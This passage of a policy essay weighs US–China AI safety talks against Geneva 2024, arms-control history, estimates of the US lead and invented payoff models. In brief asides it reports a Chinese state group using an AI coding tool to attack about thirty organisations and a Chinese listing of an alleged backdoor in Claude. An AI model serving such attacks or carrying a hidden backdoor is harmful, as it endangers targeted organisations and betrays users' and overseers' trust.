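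Stalling also requires the other side to ease off during the talks. Min estimates that there were about 30 percent fewer battles on days with negotiations. There was no similar slowdown during the US–China AI contacts of 2026. Companies in both countries kept training models, and Washington tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen meeting. The closest equivalent to a ceasefire would be Washington delaying new export controls to keep relations calm. That is a real risk, since the Trump administration reportedly held back some technology controls in the summer of 2025 to avoid upsetting trade talks.

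### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Critics of AI talks with China usually point to the one-day meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists the other Chinese participants as officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

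Four of the Chinese bodies on that list had technical or regulatory responsibilities, and the two American leaders were policy officials. This complicates the usual explanation of what went wrong. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a paper by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) for the Brookings Institution, describes American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The ministries may still have sent people who handle foreign relations rather than engineers, since the list names only agencies.

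The Americans wanted a detailed discussion of the most extreme risks. The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that they also planned to complain about China's uses of AI, and that an official had indicated beforehand that technology protection policies were not negotiable. The Chinese delegates wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules, but above all they wanted relief from export controls. They dismissed runaway AI as a theoretical worry, then spent much of their effort on chips. China's Foreign Ministry said afterwards that the Chinese side had taken a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure", in Geopolitechs' translation. The White House said its side had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Neither government announced an agreement.

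American officials who worked on the talks still disagree about what the Chinese delegates believed. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the delegates found the risk of losing control of AI abstract because China was focused on practical applications, and that they regard any American proposal for limits as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was uninterested in the most advanced AI or ignorant of its risks. He thinks China had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice.

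The complaints about chips fit both Sullivan's account and Remler's. If Sullivan is right, better evidence of danger could have changed Chinese minds, and Mythos may have done so two years later. On Remler's account, the indifference was partly a bargaining position, which easing the chip rules would have rewarded.

Geneva was not a successful stall on either account. China openly asked for something it wanted and didn't get it, and Washington tightened its chip controls again that December. Both sides may have been performing to some extent, though. According to a Project Syndicate commentary, each government wanted the rest of the world to see it talking, which resembles Min's motive of deflecting blame.

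The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons came six months after the first meeting, in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it, because each already intended to keep humans in control. The Geneva meeting went badly and may have had little to do with that decision, but it evidently didn't prevent a modest result.

### Dodge and Hochberg's case for refusal

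Dodge and Hochberg made the fullest recent case for refusing to talk in July 2026. They expect Beijing to sign limits on AI, ignore them and benefit while others comply. They claim that nobody can verify such limits, and they rely on three other premises: law binds democracies more tightly than China, a country that is behind gains from slowing the leader, and international arrangements spread the technology they are supposed to govern.

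The premise about law is the strongest. American courts can enforce a treaty against an American company, and employees or journalists can expose a company that cheats. But the Chinese Communist Party can make sure that nobody enforces the same treaty in China. The Soviet Union did something similar when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

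That case did less harm to the United States than it could have, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the country gave up nothing it still wanted. A binding limit on frontier models would be different, since a country that complied while its rival cheated could lose a valuable lead. A government that catches a rival cheating can leave the agreement, as the United States left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, so the danger comes from cheating it doesn't detect.

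Whether the follower gains from a slowdown depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same pace. The gap below is measured in months of progress at that pace.

| Arrangement | Gap after 16 months |
| --- | --- |
| No limits | 8 |
| Both work at half speed | 8 |
| Only the leader works at half speed | 0 |
| Both stop at the leader's present level | 0 |

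Dodge and Hochberg are right about the last two rows. A cap lets the follower catch up even if everyone complies. But if both work at half speed, the capability gap stays the same and the follower needs sixteen months instead of eight to reach the leader's present level.

China's behaviour in Geneva also fits poorly with Dodge and Hochberg's premise that Beijing has a "strong preference" for AI arms control. A government with that preference should have welcomed American worries about runaway AI and pressed for limits, but China's delegates did the opposite. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that Beijing wants only rules it has written itself, such as those it might promote through the World AI Cooperation Organization. That is plausible, but it is a reason to reject bad rules, which a government can do while taking part in talks.

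Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, is cited as evidence that talks can spread technology. The programme offered other countries nuclear materials and training for peaceful use, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. But Atoms for Peace was meant to transfer technology, and a discussion of how to test AI models transfers far less. An agreement to pool chips or models would be more comparable.

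Dodge and Hochberg's own examples of leakage also happened without any AI agreement. Smugglers moved restricted chips through Singapore, customers in China reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. Refusing to talk prevented none of this. The export controls they recommend might prevent such leaks, but Washington can tighten those controls while it talks, as it did in November.

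### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

People who doubt that agreements with China hold often cite a 2015 promise about hacking. In May 2014, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. The Obama administration was preparing sanctions in the summer of 2015 when Beijing sent a senior security official to Washington to head them off. On 25 September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying or provide for inspections.

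The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. It counted about 60 network break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to break into several American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement's announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign that had continued into 2018.

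The promise can't explain most of the fall that FireEye measured, because the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure. Some of the fall may not have been real, because hacking work was moving from army units to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were often harder to detect.

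Most likely, the threat of sanctions produced the promise, and the two together restrained commercial theft for a year or two. The restraint weakened as relations soured and the threat faded. So the record supports Dodge and Hochberg on durability, but it gives less support to the idea that such promises harm the party that keeps them. The Los Angeles Times reports a view in Washington that the cyber deal put American companies at a disadvantage. But the United States had always denied stealing trade secrets for its companies, so the promise itself required no sacrifice. The administration did, however, shelve the sanctions, which was a real gain for Beijing and the kind of side benefit Min describes.

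### The channels China closed in August 2022

A rival can also exploit talks by leaving them. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Within days Beijing cancelled three sets of military meetings and suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, crime and illegal migration. These subjects were unrelated to Pelosi's trip, and Beijing evidently chose them because Washington valued them.

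Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, but military contacts stayed suspended much longer. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At Woodside in November 2023, the presidents agreed to restore military contacts, and Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reports that the two countries' top generals spoke by telephone the following month.

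China used nuclear talks in the same way in 2024. It may well do so with the new incident channel in the next dispute over Taiwan, when both governments would need it most. That risk is not a reason to refuse to set one up, since a government without a channel is no better off than one whose rival has closed it. But the United States would be unwise to make concessions to keep such a channel open, or to let its emergency plans depend on it.

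### Three designs for safer talks

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, proposes the simplest safeguard, talking without signing anything. The institute warns that friendly discussions can drift into binding limits. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which left other navies planning around limits that Japan abandoned in the 1930s. The treaty was only partly to blame. In 1934 the US Navy was still smaller than the limits allowed, mainly because Congress had not provided enough money.

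Signing nothing removes the danger that only one side will comply, but it also gives up any chance of limiting what the rival builds. Taken literally, the rule is too strict even for R Street's purposes. The institute admires the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963 by signing a memorandum. An AI incident channel needs a similar signed document to settle what counts as an incident and who answers. A ban only on signing limits on AI development would remove the same danger while still allowing an incident channel.

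MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude bargaining. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, and neither government would make its own safety measures depend on the other's. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and China's policy of releasing models openly would be off the agenda. This protects Washington from making concessions in return for a promise that Beijing later breaks. It also makes a repeat of Geneva less likely if Beijing accepts the agenda, but the two governments could bargain over that too. In the Korean War, the two sides spent the first two weeks of armistice talks on the agenda.

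Parallel action is limited to the precautions each government would take anyway. Fixing a flaw that lets terrorists misuse a model is worthwhile whatever the rival does, but delaying a powerful model for six months of tests may be worthwhile only if the rival delays too. Governments can't arrange that through an exchange without negotiation.

Singer narrows the subject further, to extreme risks and how to test for them, and relies on technical experts to keep the conversation there. Together with his limits on what each side reveals, this narrow focus makes it less likely that a rival will use the meeting to collect secrets or lobby about chips. But it leaves out military uses of AI, where a misunderstanding could be most dangerous. Washington also can't choose who China sends. Technical ministries attended the Geneva talks and the discussion still turned to export controls, so delegates'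 instructions probably matter more than their expertise.

The protection a government should want depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be sincere. Suppose Washington gains 10 from a binding limit if China is sincere and loses 5 if China exploits the deal, while an exchange on testing gains it 2 or loses it 0.5 in the same two cases. If q is the probability that China is sincere, the binding limit is worth 10q − 5(1 − q) on average, and the exchange is worth 2q − 0.5(1 − q).

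With these invented numbers, Washington should stay away if q is below 0.2, hold the exchange if q is between 0.2 and 0.36, and seek the binding limit if q is above 0.36. Dodge and Hochberg would put q close to zero, whereas the R Street and Brookings writers seem to put it roughly in the middle range. Better verification would change the answer without any increase in trust. If inspectors caught cheating early enough to cut the loss from 5 to 1, the binding limit would be the best choice whenever q was above about 0.09.

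The dialogue that began in September 2026 is closest to the Brookings design. But the Treasury leads the American side, and R Street had warned in May that finance officials might negotiate binding commitments because such commitments make good summit announcements. Trump promised "joint guardrails" six months later.

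## Whether to negotiate now or wait for a stronger position

A government that trusts its safeguards may still think it would get a better deal later. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, McGuire argued that the United States should put off any agreement on AI safety until it was much further ahead of China. In his view, China will not bargain in good faith while it believes it can catch up, because limits on AI could keep it behind.

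He considers three ways to change that belief. Washington could loosen its chip controls and hope that a stronger China behaved well, or it could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing. He rejects both as gambles. He would instead close every loophole in the export controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. China would then fear American AI enough to want even modest limits on it, and it would keep the agreement because Washington's better models would help catch and punish cheating. Until then, the two governments would talk only about safety.

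McGuire also writes that models double in capability every four months. At that rate, American models would be four times as capable with an eight-month lead, about 23 times with an 18-month lead and 64 times with a 24-month lead, so he is proposing a very different relationship between the two countries.

McGuire's claim that any agreement would be impossible to verify today is hard to reconcile with his expectation that Beijing will fear detection later. Better models might help American intelligence agencies find hidden data centres, but he doesn't explain how.

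### Estimates of the American lead

McGuire's figure of eight months matches the best official estimate of that spring. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared 35 models on 16 sets of problems and placed China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. The tests DeepSeek chose showed a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is more reliable because the centre committed to its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on.

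Two months later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which briefly made the estimate look too high. The model beat the leading American models at one kind of coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with the usual estimates of a six-to-twelve-month American lead. A fellow at the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

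In tests of hacking ability, however, Kimi K3 did worse than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network in which Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, it never took full control of its target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had also fallen from third to ninth in a general ranking of models by mid-September.

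| Source | What it compared | Chinese or open models behind by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and the best closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Best open model, which is Chinese, and the best closed models, on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | Up to 9 months |

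The July figure comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported in the newsletter Import AI (2026), and is smaller than the six-to-ten-month gap the institute measured through most of 2025. The November figures come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Eight months has therefore proved fairly accurate, although all these comparisons leave out models that American companies have not released.

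Much less evidence supports McGuire's forecast of a gap of 18 to 24 months. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. American chip controls were in force throughout. Even the low end of McGuire's forecast is longer than any gap Epoch AI recorded.

McGuire could answer that the controls have never been tight. He estimates that China will make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms will have, so smuggled and rented chips matter a great deal. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that Washington can close the loopholes, because rising demand makes smuggling so profitable. Tighter controls also give Chinese buyers more reason to use domestic chips. The November chip rule will be a good test of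 the forecast, but it is too recent to have affected any model.

### Why a weaker China might be less willing

McGuire expects China to welcome limits if it falls far behind. China might instead see them as a way to lock in its inferiority, probably depending on which country they constrain. A cap at the American level would still let China catch up, but freezing both countries where they stood would preserve the American lead indefinitely.

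In *China is scared of AI* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution writes that Chinese developers are trying to speed up to narrow the gap, not asking for a pause. They also think AI that could rapidly improve itself is a long way off, partly because they have so little computing power. Chan asks why they would agree to slow down for a crisis they don't expect soon. If he is right, taking away more of their chips could make the danger seem even more remote to them.

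Pressure also fits what many in Beijing already suspect. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that before the September talks, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain the country's technology. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development that month, Chinese state media described his call as a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. McGuire's plan starts from a similar premise.

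A Chinese official could read his article and conclude that the safety dialogue was meant to keep Beijing occupied while Washington pulled ahead. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using safety talks to hold back Chinese models, which is what the export controls are meant to do.

So far, though, pressure hasn't ended the talks. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, predicted on 13 November that Washington would tighten its chip controls and that the dialogue would survive. Both happened within a week. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, is more worried about the cumulative effect. It notes that Alibaba banned Anthropic's Claude internally after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in the model, and it fears a cycle of such measures. Even if the talks survive, that won't show that McGuire is right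 to expect tighter controls to make Beijing more willing to accept limits.

### The commitment problem

Even if China agreed to a deal now, it would have to consider whether the United States would keep it once the American lead had grown. James Fearon, in his 1995 article on the causes of war, called this a commitment problem. A country that expects to be much stronger later can't credibly promise not to reopen the terms, because nobody can force it to keep its word.

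Suppose two countries share benefits worth 100 in each of two years. They agree that the leader will take 60 and the follower 40 each year, so the follower should get 80 in total. But by the second year the leader is far enough ahead to break the deal and take 80, leaving the follower 20. The follower can foresee this, so it expects only 60 in total.

If an all-out race would give the follower 65 over the two years, it races. Suppose the race wastes so much that the leader gets only 110. Both countries are then worse off than under a lasting deal, which would have given the follower 80 and the leader 120. They fail to reach that deal even though neither is mistaken about the other's strength.

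The follower would accept the deal if it could count on at least 25 in the second year. The leader would therefore have to give up part of its future advantage in a way it couldn't easily reverse, perhaps by accepting a verified cap on its own computing power. McGuire expects an eventual agreement to put "modest constraints" on American AI, but a government that had spent years building a two-year lead would face strong domestic pressure not to give any of it up.

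Announcing a plan to triple the lead makes the problem worse in the meantime, because the follower learns that any deal it signs today is temporary. The problem eases once power stops shifting, which is the best theoretical reason to wait, but nobody knows when that would happen in AI. If models begin to improve themselves quickly, a lead of 24 months might grow faster than a lead of eight.

Americans who want to get ahead first also haven't settled how far ahead is enough, and waiting without a defined end point is in practice a refusal to negotiate. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, put the question to people in Washington who wanted stricter controls so that the United States could slow down later. She reports that nobody gave her a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that anxiety about China depends less on measured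 gaps than on fears about its electricity, engineers or data, so a longer lead might not calm it.

China has a similar problem, because if Americans expect it to catch up, they have little reason to trust promises it makes while it is behind.

### What waiting has to be worth

Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on the risk of waiting. Suppose a deal now has a 30 percent chance of success and would be worth 50 to the United States, so trying for it is worth 15 on average. After waiting, the chance rises to 50 percent and the deal would be worth 60, for an average of 30. But in the meantime, China might close the gap, or a crisis might end all contact. If r is the probability that such an event leaves nothing to gain from a deal, waiting is worth 30(1 − r). It beats a single attempt now only if r is below 50 percent.

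This treats the two attempts as alternatives, but talks may still be possible later even if they fail now. If so, the United States could try now and, in the 70 percent of cases where talks fail, wait and try again. That is worth 15 + 0.7 × 30(1 − r), or 36 − 21r, which is more than the value of waiting at any level of risk.

| Risk of losing the lead or the chance | Wait | Try only now | Try now, then wait | Try now, but failure halves later prospects |
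| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30 | 15 | 36 | 25.5 |
| 25% | 22.5 | 15 | 30.8 | 22.9 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 25.5 | 20.3 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 15 | 20.3 | 17.6 |

Whether to try now depends mostly on how much a failed attempt would reduce the value of later talks. The early chance of success barely matters. If failure did no harm, an attempt would be worth making even if that chance were 5 percent instead of 30, because a deal now is worth 50 and the prospect of a later one is worth at most 30. In the last column, a failed attempt halves the value of later talks, and waiting is then better as long as the risk of loss is below about 23 percent.

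A failed attempt might do that kind of damage if China inferred weakness from the offer, Washington delayed chip controls to protect the talks, or American voters lost patience with diplomacy. McGuire's own plan would avoid the delay in chip controls by tightening them throughout. That makes an early proposal less risky, which weakens his reason for postponing one.

The risk of losing the lead while waiting is probably not negligible. Epoch AI estimates that the lead has varied between four and 14 months over three years. A deal may also become less likely. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts only about two dozen frontier laboratories in both countries combined, and argues that rules will become harder to agree on as commercial networks spread.

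### Acheson and the hydrogen bomb

American governments have delayed talks to build up strength before. In February 1950, six months after the first Soviet atomic test, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told reporters that the way to deal with Moscow was to create "situations of strength". Talks could follow once the West had rearmed. After war broke out in Korea that June, American defence spending more than tripled.

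Two years later, a panel advising Acheson's own department suggested trying to negotiate before the United States grew stronger. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, chaired the panel. The United States was preparing to test the first hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Panel member Vannevar Bush, who had run American science during the war, wanted to postpone the test and propose that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union carry one out.

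Bush's proposed standstill on hydrogen bomb tests needed no inspectors, because a test is so large that the other side would detect it from far away. If the Soviet Union had tested, the United States could then have gone ahead with its own test. The standstill had to begin before the first test, while neither country had an advantage. After an American test, it would have locked in an American lead, which Moscow had good reason to refuse.

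Senior officials rejected the proposal in October 1952, and the United States tested its device on 1 November. The Soviet Union exploded a smaller bomb with some hydrogen fuel in August 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. By refusing, the United States gained a lead of about three years, but it didn't turn that lead into an agreement.

Stalin would probably have said no. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But asking would have delayed the American programme by only a few months, and it was ahead. McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary, later called the episode a missed chance to stop the hydrogen bomb. That is too strong for something so unlikely to succeed, but the decision not to ask looks poor given how little the United States stood to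 lose.

Waiting didn't produce the position Acheson wanted, either. Between 1950 and 1962, the American stockpile grew from about 300 nuclear weapons to more than 25,000, and the Soviet one from about five to more than 3,000. The United States still had far more weapons, but it was much more vulnerable than before because Soviet weapons could now destroy American cities.

### US–Soviet talks before the Cuban Missile Crisis

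McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration, draws a different lesson from the Cold War. He writes that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" before the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within a year of the crisis, the two countries signed the hotline agreement and a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. He thinks Chinese leaders lack the sense of danger that the crisis gave US and Soviet leaders.

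In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a network for detecting nuclear tests. That autumn, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while their diplomats negotiated a ban. None of them tested from early November 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961.

In December 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and lets each original signatory inspect any station there at any time. The Soviet Union had therefore accepted inspection on demand nearly three years before the Cuban missile crisis, although it had no secrets in Antarctica worth protecting.

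McGuire has reasonable replies. The test halt rested on separate announcements that each government could withdraw, and Moscow ended it with a series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion in history. The Antarctic Treaty covered a place where nobody wanted to fight. Before 1963, no signed agreement had limited anything that either superpower was keen to do with its weapons. That narrower claim is true, and it matters most for limits on frontier models.

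But the earlier talks made the later success possible. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet Union rejected it, but the treaty all three governments signed a year later banned tests in the same three environments. The crisis probably made the leaders more willing to agree, but they couldn't have settled on a text in nine months without five years of work on what instruments could detect.

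The same period is also relevant to McGuire's hope that a follower becomes more reasonable as it falls further behind. In 1961 American officials discovered that the United States was well ahead in long-range missiles, and they announced it that October. The next summer Moscow began shipping medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up the difference, instead of seeking limits. The 1963 treaty came while the United States was still far ahead, so a large lead doesn't rule out an agreement, but in this case the world came close to nuclear war first.

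### Iran from 2003 to 2015

In May 2003, weeks after American forces took Baghdad, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran sent Washington a one-page outline of a broad settlement with Iran. Iran would open its nuclear programme fully to inspectors and stop material support for Palestinian armed groups. In return, the United States would end sanctions and give up any attempt to overthrow Iran's government. The Bush administration did not reply, and it complained to Switzerland about the ambassador.

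Whether this was really an Iranian offer is still disputed. The ambassador, Tim Guldimann, said he had worked on the text with a well-connected Iranian diplomat and that the supreme leader agreed with most of it. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, said officials couldn't tell which parts came from Tehran and which from Guldimann. A short, private reply could have tested whether the offer was real, with little risk. Washington was also at its strongest then, with an army in a neighboring country, so this is a case in which the stronger side waited and its position got worse.

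| Date | Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | Fewer than 200 | Washington left the Swiss message unanswered |
| March 2005 | Enrichment paused | Iran offered European governments a first stage of 3,000; they wanted none |
| November 2013 | About 19,000 installed, about 10,000 of them enriching | An interim deal froze the programme |
| July 2015 | About 5,060 allowed to enrich | Final agreement |

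From 2006, the United States said it would join talks only if Iran first stopped enriching uranium. Iran refused and kept building centrifuges. The final agreement's limit of about 5,000 centrifuges was a considerable achievement by then, but it was higher than the number Europe had rejected ten years earlier.

Waiting also helped Washington. Good Authority's *Trump and Rubio dismantled U.S. diplomacy. It’s making the Iran War harder* (2026) credits the 2015 deal to severe sanctions by many countries, which took years of diplomacy to assemble. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013. The deal's inspections were also more detailed than those in the 2003 proposal. Both sides therefore had more to trade than in 2003. Two other changes also help explain the timing. Iranians had elected a more conciliatory president in June 2013, and Washington had quietly accepted that Iran could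 keep some enrichment.

What happened next illustrates the commitment problem. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Good Authority reports that the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. A Chinese official weighing an American promise on AI would surely consider that record.

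### North Korea and strategic patience

The Obama administration took a similar approach to North Korea from 2009, which officials called strategic patience. It kept up sanctions and declined full negotiations unless Pyongyang first took steps towards giving up its nuclear weapons. The one significant exception was a deal in February 2012 to exchange food aid for a halt in nuclear and missile tests. It collapsed within weeks, when North Korea announced a satellite launch.

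North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, four of them during Obama's presidency. The first of those four came in May 2009, four months after he took office, so his policy of "strategic patience" can hardly have caused it. The last, in September 2016, was many times as powerful as the 2006 test. In March 2017 the new secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, declared the policy over.

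Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared 25 years of talks between the United States and North Korea with the record of North Korean missile launches, nuclear tests and other provocations. They found fewer provocations while the two governments were negotiating. Supporters of engagement often cite this as evidence that talks restrain North Korea.

A pause in testing could easily lead to talks rather than result from them. American presidents are more willing to meet after a quiet spell, and North Korea may stop testing when it has already decided to talk. Kim Jong Un announced in late 2017 that his nuclear force was complete, so he may have had less to test by the time of the 2018 diplomacy. Chinese pressure or a change of leader could also affect both talks and tests.

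A better comparison would look at talks that ended for reasons unconnected with North Korea's behaviour. The missile talks that George W. Bush's administration broke off in early 2001, after his election, nearly fit that description, yet Pyongyang kept its pause in long-range missile tests for another five years. One case doesn't prove that talks are useless, but it is a reason not to read too much into the overall pattern. Counts of tests also leave out other weapons work. In the 1990s, a negotiated freeze stopped North Korea's plutonium production while the government secretly sought equipment to enrich uranium.

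Strategic patience alone did not improve the American position on North Korea. The policy assumed that time favoured Washington, but by 2017 North Korea had a larger arsenal and missiles that could reach the United States. A negotiated freeze might also have failed.

### Trading chips for safety commitments

Washington might get Chinese commitments more quickly by easing its export controls in exchange for Beijing's promise of stricter safety measures. Chinese officials came close to asking for this in Geneva in 2024, when they tied progress on safety to the removal of the controls.

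Hawks object that trading advanced chips for promises is unequal, because a company can use the chips for years while a government can abandon its promise the next day. McGuire compares selling chips to helping the Soviet Union build nuclear weapons. The trade would also shorten the lead that he thinks makes China cautious.

Supporters of dialogue reject such a deal for other reasons. Singer wrote in May 2026 that Washington should turn one down, as it did in 2024, and he doesn't want a grand bargain over AI competition either. MacCarthy and Schonander think each country should adopt safety measures because it needs them. If Washington made concessions in exchange for precautions against a terrorist with a dangerous model, Beijing would have a reason to withhold the next precaution until it got another concession. Every dispute over chips would also hold up the talks.

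China may now have little interest in the trade. Neither government mentioned export controls in its account of the September 2026 summit. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) attributes this largely to Beijing's growing confidence in its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. Beijing also capped purchases of Nvidia's H200, the best chip Chinese companies can buy under American rules.

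American chips are still better. Bessent told CNBC in November that China was "probably many years behind", The Straits Times reported. But Beijing seems willing to accept weaker chips for a while to stop depending on a supplier that can cut it off. A government that waits to use American chips as a bargaining counter will therefore probably get less for them, even while they remain better.

Trading China access to rented chips would be safer than trading the chips themselves, because an American supplier could cut off access if China broke its word. Singer's objection to trading concessions for safety would still apply, and the US government moved in the opposite direction with its November rule.

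## What happens when others write the rules without the refuser

Other governments keep meeting about AI while Washington and Beijing weigh whether to bargain now or later. If a government stays away, the others may write rules it dislikes and expect its companies to follow them. A rival that attends may also seem the more willing partner and win support it can use on other issues.

Neither loss is large if the rules would achieve little without the absent country. Suppose a safety rule halves serious accidents among the developers it covers, and the signatories' companies do a tenth of the world's frontier training. If accidents are proportional to training, the rule prevents 5 percent of serious accidents worldwide. Nearly all frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, so a limit on training that left out both countries would have little effect.

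The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it trained them. American developers that want European customers have to comply, although the United States had no vote on the law.

### Refusals in Paris, A Coruña and New York

In February 2025 France hosted the AI summit that followed those at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. China, India and the EU were among about 60 signatories to a statement calling for inclusive, ethical and safe AI. The United States and Britain did not sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

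The Paris statement created no obligations, so neither country lost a say in any binding rules by refusing to sign it. Britain's standing in AI safety doesn't seem to have suffered either, since it became coordinator of the testing institutes' network ten months later. In February 2026 the United States and China both signed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi, which relied on voluntary measures. The Paris refusal probably mattered mainly for appearances, because China signed a statement that Britain turned down, fifteen months after British politicians had argued over whether China should attend the Bletchley Park summit.

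The next refusal involved both superpowers. It came at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea, which was held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The summit's outcome document sets out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Dawn reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it at the summit. The number had reached 40 by late February, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and the list later published in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* has 45 names.

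| REAIM summit | States endorsing the document | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | Did not | Did not |

The two powers' reasons for refusing are less clear. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to hold themselves back while adversaries moved ahead. That can't be the whole explanation, since the document isn't legally binding and a signatory could have kept building whatever it liked.

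It also isn't clear that the absence of the United States and China caused the fall in support. China stayed out in 2024, and the number of endorsements still went up. In A Coruña, delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint texts, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS also mentions the dispute over Greenland and a long delay in holding the summit. It thinks the summit series could survive without the superpowers because middle powers created it.

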